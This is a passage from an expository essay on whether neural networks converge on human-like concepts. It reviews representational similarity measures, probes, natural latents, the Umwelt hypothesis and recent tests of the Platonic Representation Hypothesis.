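Conversely, networks that compute the same function can represent it differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input in its domain. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing parents from a set of 15. The researchers gave the other network the same design, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual training procedure, until it drew a practically identical skull.

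Each neuron's activity across all the pixels forms a picture, so the researchers could look at every step of the drawing. In the bred network, the left and right halves mirrored each other from the early layers on, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The other network was symmetrical only at the output. When the researchers varied individual weights in the bred network, one changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, whereas such changes in the other network distorted the picture irregularly.

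Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network has separate machinery for things that follow the same rule, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others. To check whether the orderly features might exist in the second network as mixtures of neurons, they looked at principal components and varied the weights in random directions, and still found disorder.

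This evidence comes from a toy problem in a position paper. Picbreeder's visitors also had reason to keep pictures that varied in interesting ways, so the bred network may be unusually orderly. The paper offers only hints about large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues argue that the underlying disorder could persist, as it did in the network that drew a perfect skull.

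The skull experiment matters for concepts because the networks produce the same image, pixel for pixel, but respond differently when their weights are changed. The bred network would be much easier to adapt to draw a skull with a wider mouth. Researchers can test a language model on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so a similar hidden difference might also affect its output on an input they never tried.

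Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the mathematics for a simple case, a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. Its output is y = W₂W₁x, and its internal representation of the input x is h = W₁x. For any matrix Q that has an inverse,

W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x.

The network on the right has the representation Qh instead of h but gives the same output for every input. If Q is a rotation, CKA between the two representations is 1, but if Q stretches one direction, CKA falls. For the four objects from the first example, multiplying the first coordinate by ten gives a CKA of about 0.71 between the original and stretched versions. The outputs stay the same because the next layer divides that coordinate by ten.

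Braun and colleagues described all the weights that solve a given task perfectly and found that most of these solutions allow almost any internal arrangement. For example, they chose weights that made the internal representations of a set of items form the outline of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, they rearranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the network's answers on the training images. In their simulations, how well one representation predicted another depended mainly on the kind of solution each network used, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

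Ordinary training does not produce contrived encodings like the elephant, and the same paper suggests why. If the weights are slightly noisy, as connections between neurons are, the expected error grows with the size of the internal activations and of the output weights, so the best solutions keep both small. These solutions all have the same pairwise similarities between items, which the task and the training data determine. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does optimising for performance on new data. Gradient descent may itself favour solutions with small weights. Similar representations in two systems could therefore reflect a shared pressure towards robust solutions rather than a shared function, though this would still be a real form of convergence.

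*Contravariance Theory* (2026) defends the measures more strongly, arguing that the smallest solutions to hard tasks must agree in their core geometry and that disagreement comes from parts of the representation that the task does not need. Those parts can still dominate a raw RSA or CKA score, and duplicating some units can change the score. The paper also cites a comparison in which RSA and CKA tracked behaviour better than predicting one representation from another by regression. The scores are therefore informative in practice but unreliable for any particular pair of systems, because two systems can score low despite sharing a function, or high despite differing.

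### Probes and interventions

Researchers have better tools than similarity scores for finding out what a network does with its representations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a standard that combines the two, under which a pattern represents something if researchers can reliably read that thing from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way.

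This standard distinguishes the two systems in both worked examples. A probe for cracks would succeed on system X and do no better than guessing on system Y. In the other example, probes would find handles and hollowness in both systems, but an intervention would reveal the difference. Changing the jam jar's first coordinate from −1 to +1 makes system A call it a cup but does not change system B's answer.

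Usama and Chang combined the two methods on language models. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied the probe to another model. Across 14 models, the probe's predictions were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the labels were shuffled and 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on. This changed 1.5 per cent of the answers on the five problems that all the models had solved, and 5.5 per cent on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved.

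They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. This is a reasonable reading, but the shared signal predicts correctness only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A model can also produce an answer without representing whether that answer will be right, so even a capable model may have little use for this information. Their method also removed only linearly encoded information. The experiment is better evidence that readable information can go unused than that models in general reason differently.

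Interventions have other limits. A failed intervention doesn't prove that a network doesn't use a feature, because the network may have a second copy elsewhere. Braun and colleagues' duplicated units show that this is possible. A successful intervention may push the activations into a state that no real input produces. Researchers who choose which features to test by looking for the strongest patterns will also tend to miss features like the hard one in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can fit all the same observations yet respond differently to intervention. Requiring them to match under intervention as well rules out many alternatives but can still leave more than one.

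Researchers could partly answer dxu's question for two artificial networks by changing the "cup" direction in each by a comparable amount and checking whether the same inferences change in both, including for cups unlike those used to find the direction. Agreement would be good evidence that the networks share that much of the concept. Researchers can rarely change a particular pattern of brain activity in people as precisely, so they have to rely more on how people group things and what they infer.

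## Reasons to expect shared concepts, and their conditions

Some researchers have theoretical arguments, independent of similarity scores, for expecting networks to share our concepts. The premises of each argument hold better for some concepts than for others.

### Efficiency

Cannell writes that physics permits only a "narrow pareto efficient solution set". A design is Pareto efficient if no alternative is better in one respect, such as accuracy, without being worse in another, such as energy use. If only a few such designs exist, and both evolution and engineering push towards them, brains and networks should end up alike.

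This is the sparse coding argument applied to the whole mind. It works well for edges, but to work for concepts too, it needs four premises:

- The two systems receive data with the same higher-level regularities.
- They have a use for the same distinctions.
- They face similar costs.
- Few solutions come close to the best one.

The premise about trade-offs is doubtful even for vision. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that people see sharply only in a small central part of the visual field, and that the brain would have to be about ten times as large to process the whole field that sharply. A network that receives every part of a photograph at the same resolution doesn't face this trade-off. A Pareto-efficient set can also contain very different solutions, such as a quick, rough way of recognising cups and a slow, exact one.

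Whether two systems need the same distinctions depends on the concept. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers three kinds. It argues that perceptual concepts, such as dogs and tables, will probably drift little from ours once a system can pick out the same things as people, because there may be no better way to tell dogs from other animals than by the features people already use. It argues that alien theoretical concepts, by contrast, are very likely. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts of matter with more useful ones, and a more capable system could likewise replace ours. Specialised concepts, such as a pawn in chess, exist only because somebody invented an activity that needs them.

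According to the essay, an AI might also keep familiar concepts because inventing new ones takes computation, and using them may too. Predicting a cannonball's path takes much less computation with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics. But a new concept can also make a hard problem easy, and the extra computation matters less for a system with more computing power. This argument is therefore weakest for scientific and strategic concepts, which a very capable system might well use in its plans.

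### Learning from human output

Cannell's other argument, which doesn't depend on V1, is that LLMs are distillations of human brains because they learn to predict what people wrote. In machine learning, distillation means training one network to reproduce the output of another.

To predict the word after "She drank her coffee and washed the", a model has to give "cup" and "mug" a higher probability than "vase". Training on billions of such sentences penalises any grouping that leads to predictions that don't match human usage. This is a good reason to expect LLMs to learn the categories people mark in language. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* mentions a stronger view, that learning a language amounts to learning the kinds of thing the language describes, and calls it partly correct.

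The argument doesn't show that a model that can predict how people use a category also thinks with it. An anthropologist can learn exactly how a community classifies spirits without believing in spirits or using the classification to decide anything. A model might likewise predict human usage accurately but use different distinctions to solve some problems. The two networks that drew the same skull show that networks can produce the same output with different internal structures. Writers also leave out much of what they know, such as how a full cup feels in the hand.

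The distillation argument is weaker for systems that learn by trial and error, because they adjust to a reward for success instead of copying human examples. We have little reason to expect a program that learns chess only by playing against itself to divide positions the way human commentators do. Developers often train a model on text first and then on rewards. The model starts with human categories, but the second stage reinforces them only where they help it earn rewards.

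Developers' preferences may have a similar effect. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI researchers often try to build systems that mimic human reasoning, and that they favour designs that suit the available hardware. Networks could then become more human-like even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Many tasks, large capacity and simplicity

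Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. They suggest three pressures that could cause this.

The first is the number of tasks. Fewer representations work for both naming cups and predicting which ones will leak than for naming alone, but there can still be infinitely many. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, rearranging a layer and adjusting the next one to compensate leaves every output unchanged, so no number of tasks can rule out such rearrangements. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that convergence also requires tasks that together span the space of variables underlying the data.

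Huh and colleagues suggest that scarce energy or computing power could favour shortcuts that suit one purpose and do not reflect reality. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* argues that limited energy could instead help, by removing activity that the tasks do not require. Both could be right, since limited resources may favour shortcuts in a system with one task and general features in a system with many.

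Huh and colleagues' second pressure is capacity. Larger networks are more likely to get close to the best representation, which would make them converge if there is only one or if the best ones are alike. But human representations might be far from the best, in which case larger networks could become less like us as they become more like one another.

The third pressure is a bias towards simplicity. Many internal arrangements fit the same data, and deep networks tend to find simple ones. Huh and colleagues think this bias gets stronger as networks grow. However, simplicity depends on the system that is learning, so an arrangement that is easy for a transformer to learn may be hard for a brain.

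Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. The learner in this world is contrastive, which means that it learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or were picked at random. If the world is smooth enough and training succeeds, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b will equal, up to a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

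PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose cups and coffee each make up 10 per cent of events, and 4 per cent of neighbouring pairs consist of a cup and then coffee. Chance alone would give 1 per cent, so the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A learner given a picture of each event and a learner given a word for it would both arrive at 1.39.

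This works only if every event has exactly one picture and one word, and every picture and word belongs to exactly one event. Suppose instead that half the cups are cracked, and the pictures show the cracks but the text always says "cup". If uncracked cups account for 3.5 of the 4 percentage points, the picture learner gets 1.95 for uncracked cups and 0 for cracked ones, while the text learner still gets 1.39 for both.

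Huh and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that two representations can align only as far as their inputs share information and their networks have the capacity to use it. For example, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech. The argument is also about pairs of events, which may not be enough to capture a concept that depends on how several things are related, just as pairs of pixels were not enough to capture a line.

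### A proof for linear networks

Restricted settings allow stronger conclusions. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a result from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about networks without nonlinear steps. Each network has a block of layers that it trains, with a fixed linear layer before the block and another after it:

output = M_out · W_D … W₂W₁ · M_in · x.

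Two such networks can differ in width, depth and fixed layers, and can receive the same data in different forms, as long as neither form loses information. Ziyin and Chuang proved that after ideal training, every layer in one block has the same representation as every layer in the other, apart from rotation and overall scale.

The result is surprising because almost all sets of weights that minimise the error lack this property. The explanation is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Its random steps act roughly like a small extra penalty on the average squared gradient, which measures how strongly single examples would change the weights.

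A network with two weights shows how this penalty favors some equally accurate solutions over others. Suppose the correct output is 6x plus random noise, so the weights must multiply to 6. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 37 for weights of 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and 12 when both are √6. With one unit per layer, the solutions differ only in scale, which doesn't affect alignment as defined here. In wider networks, solutions can also differ in how much they stretch some directions relative to others, and the same kind of penalty then favors representations that match.

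None of Huh and colleagues' three pressures causes this agreement. The competing solutions all compute the same function, so they are equally simple as functions and need the same capacity, and there is only one task. Ziyin and Chuang also list conditions that break perfect alignment:

- The training uses weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.
- The weights change smoothly, without the random steps.
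- The two networks learn differently transformed versions of the labels.
- One network gets stuck before it reaches the lowest error.
- Each network's data contain relevant information that the other's lack.
- The matching solution is too unstable for training to reach.

Weight decay is an awkward item on this list because Huh and colleagues cite it as a possible source of the simplicity bias that they expect to cause convergence. The condition about labels also matters for the dispute between Cannell and dxu. If two networks predict a cup's height and weight, just measuring the weight in different units can change how they represent the cup. Systems with different goals may differ at least as much. The middle layers in this model do little meaningful computation, so their perfect agreement is weak evidence about layers that have to form concepts.

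The proof shows that training alone can produce shared representations, but we still lack a complete explanation for real networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats common representations as a phenomenon that such a theory would have to explain.

### What "up to a linear transformation" leaves open

Klindt and colleagues use an identifiability theorem under which nonlinear networks recover the hidden variables behind their data up to a linear transformation. The theorem assumes that the world has a definite set of such variables, which they call somewhat controversial and compare to positing an ideal Platonic reality. They argue that a similar result holds if the variables are just features that someone could extract from the data.

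A linear transformation can change which things are similar. Suppose two variables describe a cup, its size and whether it is cracked, and compare three cups:

| Cup | Size, crack | Distance from the first cup in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and sound | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Large and sound | (1, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| Small and cracked | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Network B represents size five times as strongly as network A does, though both have recovered the variables perfectly in the theorem's sense. If they generalise to whatever is nearest, B will treat a small cracked cup much like a small uncracked one. In A, the small cracked cup is no closer to the small uncracked cup than a large uncracked cup is. The theorem also allows mixtures, so a network might have one neuron for size plus crack and another for size minus crack.

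Under further assumptions, sparse coding can separate such mixtures and recover the variables up to their order and scale. The order does not matter, but the scale can affect generalisation, as it does here. Adding features together can also lose the relations between them. Klindt and colleagues note that the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle. Many concepts depend on such relations, so even a complete set of shared features would not be enough to represent them.

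### Natural latents

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has developed a theory of why different minds might use the same concepts. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, its central hypothesis is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information, and that many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries of this information as people do.

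Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's terms. They use "latent" for a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. If X₁ and X₂ are two observable parts of the world, a latent Λ is natural when it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once the agent knows Λ, neither part tells it anything more about the other.
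- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Either part alone determines Λ, with at most ε bits of uncertainty left.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium shows both redundancy and mediation. It is redundant because each of two well-separated chunks of the gas contains enough molecules to determine it almost exactly. It mediates between the chunks because, once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

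Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part holds because everything the two observables share must pass through Bob's latent. Alice's latent can be read from either observable, so it is part of what they share and Bob's latent determines it. For the "only if" part, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

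The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

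Natural latents do not always exist. For example, an old cup may have a worn rim and a faded pattern, which go together because both come with age. Age might satisfy mediation, but redundancy fails because neither sign alone is enough to tell how old the cup is. Many everyday concepts probably rest on clues that are weak on their own. Combining clues can help. The bias of a die is a good approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls, even though you can learn little about it from a single roll. The agents' predictions must also match closely, since even a slight difference between them can make a disproportionately large difference to natural latents.

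The meaning of "translatable" matters even more for shared concepts, because the theorem shows that a translation exists but does not show that Bob has the concept. In the proof, Bob may use the complete state of a chunk of gas as his latent. The temperature is then a function of what he represents, but he need not calculate it, group gases by it or use it to decide anything. Wentworth and Lorell do give a reason to expect him to use it. Their intuition, which they do not prove, is that a system with limited capacity for passing on information will tend to keep the smallest variable that suffices.

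### Published criticism

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan separated Wentworth's mathematical account of abstractions from the hypothesis that many minds learn similar ones. The hypothesis could be true even if the account is wrong. They criticised the research programme's progress, relevance to alignment and methods, and argued that several key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth largely accepted the last point. He had assumed, from experience with physics, that the constraints shared between parts of a system would have few dimensions, and he agreed that this may not be true in general.

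A later proof also failed. The theory has a looser, "stochastic" version of natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever one exists, a latent of the stricter kind also exists, with comparable error. They offered a bounty for a proof and then published their own. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred and Jeremy spent about 20 hours working through that proof and found a fatal flaw. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof, but they posted a new one in August 2026, which other researchers have had little time to check. The translation theorem does not depend on this conjecture because it uses the stricter definition.

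### A perfect predictor that need not think like us

AIXI, dxu's counterexample in the 2023 thread, relies on Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next piece of data by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program of L bits gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so a program 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI uses these predictions to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI can run on a real computer, because the calculation would never end.

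AIXI meets the conditions that Cannell's argument relies on, similar data and a similar objective, and it also has perfect inference. But its best program might simulate physics particle by particle and contain nothing that corresponds to "cup".

Cannell replied that a Solomonoff predictor would recreate actual human brains. People write human text, so an unlimited search for programs that produce it would find simulated worlds with people in them, and sampling text from the predictor would amount to reading what those people wrote. Dxu answered that people represent one another nothing like this, since nobody predicts a friend by running an exact copy of the friend's brain. The simulation would also contain a great deal besides people, so the plans need not come from the humans in it.

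Dxu was right that a system can contain a complete model of human concepts without using them as its own. But the AIXI counterexample does less to weaken the efficiency argument, because AIXI has unlimited computing power, whereas brains and networks have to work within limits. Cannell made a related point when he distinguished an explicit preference for short plans from an implicit preference for simple models of the world. Real networks have to summarise, and "cup" is a useful summary. AIXI still shows that greater capacity alone need not make a system more human-like. How much this matters in practice depends on how limited future systems' computing power is.

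### The Umwelt hypothesis

Biologists use the word Umwelt for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. A bee, for example, can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. In Bosch and colleagues' theory, a system's Umwelt depends on its surroundings, senses, possible actions, goals and resources, and determines its representations. A network's Umwelt depends on its design, training data and objective. Two systems' representations agree where these constraints overlap, so agreement will usually be partial.

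Bosch and colleagues argue that differences between systems' representations can be adaptations. A network that recognises dog breeds and one that detects tumours need different features, and neither has a worse model of the world. In their view, a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not represent flowers the way people do. By contrast, if every capable system is converging on one best representation, any difference means that at least one of them has not reached it.

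They accept that some concepts may be universal. Echolocation, sight and touch can all reveal a solid obstacle, so animals with very different senses may all represent obstacles. They also concede that a sufficiently large model might contain every Umwelt, but they expect it would need a way to select what matters for a given purpose, so only parts of it would resemble any one animal.

The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that language models will agree closely with people on distinctions that text often describes, and less on those that depend on having a body. It also fits the evidence that some differences between people and networks are systematic. But it could explain almost any result after the fact, by attributing agreement to shared constraints and disagreement to different ones. The ferret experiments raised a similar problem for sparse coding, which could explain either an increase or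 a decrease in sparseness. A fair test would have to specify which constraints two systems share, and predict where they will agree, before anyone compares their representations.

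## How far networks converge with each other

In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks approach the same model of reality even when one is trained only on photographs and another only on text. If this is right, their representations should grow more alike, even in detail, as the networks improve. The Umwelt hypothesis holds instead that each network adapts to its own data and task, so their representations should agree only where those data and tasks overlap. Huh and colleagues offered measurements to support their view. In 2026 several groups repeated and extended those measurements, with mixed results.

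### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other, using mutual kNN on photographs of places. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another closely, while weaker models varied more.

They then compared vision models with language models. The two kinds of model cannot receive the same input, so the researchers gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. The test set had 1,024 such pairs, and k was 10. Suppose one picture shows a cup. The vision model's ten nearest pictures might include a bowl, a jug and a white hat, while the language model's ten nearest captions might include those of the same bowl and jug and of a coffee plantation. The bowl and the jug are on both lists, so they count towards the score.

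The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models better. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, scored higher than the others, but further training to label photographs undid some of this agreement.

Even so, the scores only reached 0.16. At that score, two models share on average 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference between the models. They found that more detailed captions raised the score, so part of the gap probably comes from what short captions leave out.

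### Neighbours and overall arrangement

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs with 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. The representations had from about 200 to about 8,000 dimensions, so chance alone would give these combinations very different CKA scores. Correcting for chance reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual kNN stayed near 0.85.

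Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but that there is little evidence they converge on the overall arrangement of items. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They see it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis rather than a refutation, since two representations with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

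*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes Gröger and colleagues' conclusion about overall arrangement. The chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer's activations effectively vary in, so it differs from layer to layer. Gröger and colleagues' correction uses the highest chance score from any pair of layers, even if the two models agree most at a different pair.

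In an example with invented numbers, a small language model agrees best with a vision model at a layer where CKA is 0.40, and the highest chance score at any layer is 0.20. The corrected score is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. A larger language model reaches 0.50, but one of its other layers has a chance score of 0.40, so its corrected score is only 0.17. The larger model gets the lower corrected score even if chance contributes no more at its best layer than it did at the small model's.

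Something like this happened with LLaMA-1, a family of language models, where the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models, without knowing how well the models agreed. The trend in corrected CKA kept its sign when they chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end.

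The two groups draw conflicting conclusions from the same measure on the same kind of data. Shi and colleagues have the better argument on the narrow point, because a correction that can reverse a trend by itself can't establish that the trend was never there. But they leave open whether overall arrangements converge. Their paper dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had hardly any time to check it. Choosing layers in advance looks like the safer design for now, because it doesn't require a search for the best pair.

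A high mutual kNN score and a low CKA score can both be correct for the same pair of networks. Suppose every distance between items in one network is the square root of the corresponding distance in another. Each item then has the same neighbours in the same order in both networks, so mutual kNN is 1, but CKA can be well below 1. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, two learners with different training objectives can end up related in much this way, with all their distances in the same order but not equal.

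### Whether the distances agree

You and colleagues noticed that the Aristotelian argument compares two measures that differ in two ways. Mutual kNN covers only nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA covers all items and takes distances into account. To separate the two differences, they needed a measure that covers all items but ignores distances.

You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. For 1,024 items it has 1,023 links. They built one tree for the vision model and one for the language model, and counted the links that appear in both. All 204 combinations shared more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more. The results had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual kNN. You and colleagues concluded that relations between items converge across the whole set as well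 as locally.

They then took distances into account again, using their weighted variant of mutual kNN and a matching variant for tree links. A parameter τ (tau) sets how closely a link's lengths in the two models must agree. The second column below gives the weight of a link that is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other.

| τ | Weight at a 10 per cent mismatch | Score left, neighbours | Score left, tree links |
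|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last row uses a severe requirement, which makes its result look dramatic. All three rows are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by 15 to 20 per cent on average. You and colleagues point out that the scores have to fall as the requirement gets stricter. They put more weight on the trend, because agreement also rose less steeply with model capability, both for neighbours and for the tree. They found the same pattern in 143 combinations of video and language models.

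The claim about the whole set is weaker than it first appears. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest link that can attach the item to the rest. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of those shared by the vision and language trees. The tree therefore mostly repeats mutual kNN with k = 1, which would explain why the two measures follow each other so closely. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size. Their objection doesn't affect the finding about distances.

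### How fine the agreement is

All these studies used about a thousand items. In a set that small, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Two models may then pick the same neighbour only because the set contains nothing closer.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and looking for their neighbours in much larger collections. With more items to choose from, a vision model and a language model can make different but reasonable matches. The vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while the language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car.

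For one vision model and one language model, agreement fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Most of the remaining matches in the large collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

A larger collection doesn't automatically lower the scores. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The scores between vision and language models also held steady when Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, at 1 per cent of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million. A vision model and a language model agree on roughly what kind of thing is in a picture, but mostly not on which other items it resembles most.

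Koepke and colleagues present this as a correction to Gröger and colleagues, who had found that local agreement survives. They disagree mostly about what counts as local. Gröger and colleagues use the word for ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1 per cent of the set, which Koepke and colleagues call coarse. Shi and colleagues add that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger set, so the fall in agreement at least partly reflects a change of scale. The measurements are compatible with this explanation, but two fully converged networks would agree at every scale, so the fall still counts against the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis.

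One possible explanation is that captions leave out too much. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories, using captions of up to 500 words written by another AI model. Longer captions increased the similarity between vision and language models only up to 100 to 250 words, where it reached 83 to 92 per cent of the CKA score between two vision models. On RSA, which compares the order of all the distances, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent. The language models' scores with each other were 0.94 to 0.98, even for the order of pictures within one category. Each kind of model thus has a consistent fine structure of its own. Five hundred words still omit most of what a photograph contains, so missing information may explain some of the remaining gap.

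Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but differ in fine structure. Their results within single categories, where the differences are finest, fit this less well. There, the score for a vision model and a language model was 77 to 85 per cent of the score for two vision models, compared with 51 to 58 per cent for the whole collection. The models seem to agree on more than category labels, though not enough to pick the same nearest neighbours from a large collection.

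The trend with capability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues ran the original 1,024-item test on 55 language models, including recent ones. Models that outperformed the strongest one in Huh and colleagues' set on tests of science, general knowledge, logic or arithmetic matched vision models less well than the old trend predicted, and their matching scores had levelled off. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured capability by how well models predict text or complete everyday scenarios. They kept the vision models fixed, so the matching scores might rise again with better vision models.

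These results fit the Umwelt hypothesis better than the Platonic one. Models trained on the same kind of data agree well, while those trained on different kinds agree mainly on broad groupings.

Convergence may depend on a network's design as well as its data. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict how a simulated scene would change after an action, such as a push. The predictors shared a design but took input from different vision networks. During training, those fed by transformers generally became more alike, while the one fed by ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed different. The researchers attribute this to architecture, but the ResNet version was also by far the worst at planning, with a success rate of 26 per cent on one pushing task against 90 per cent for the reference model. It may have stayed different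 because it hadn't learned the task well. Huh and colleagues would predict this for a weak model.

In the same study, the researchers tested function by joining layers from two predictors with a small adapter and training only the adapter. Several of the combined networks planned nearly as well as the originals, so one predictor's representation must contain most of the information the other needs, in a form that a small network can translate.

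### Similar problems, different answers

Two language models might represent a problem similarly but solve it differently. Usama and Chang looked for this in 16 models, 14 with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and two with about 70 billion. They reused the 800 problems from their probe experiment, 200 from each subject. The truthfulness problems are about popular misconceptions.

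For each of the 14 smaller models, Usama and Chang found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct, and treated that layer as the start of the decision. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before it and 0.274 in the layers after it, and CKA fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that the models encode a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently.

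The drop has other possible causes. The last layers of a language model prepare the next word in that model's own vocabulary, so two models may have reached the same answer in the same way and differ only in how they begin the reply. CKA's chance level is also lower in layers whose activations vary along fewer directions, which could explain part of the drop. The same paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two figures come from differently chosen layers. The result is a reason not to assume that similar encoding means similar reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much the reasoning differs.

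Usama and Chang also found that the models' representations were more alike on problems most of them failed. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The two largest models showed a similar gap. This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, under which models should agree most where they represent the world correctly.

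The gap varied a great deal by subject.

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Truthfulness | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

In mathematics, the models were more alike on the problems they solved (CKA of 0.89) than on those they did not (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that only a few methods lead to the right answer to an arithmetic problem, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, whereas a science question can be answered in several ways. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

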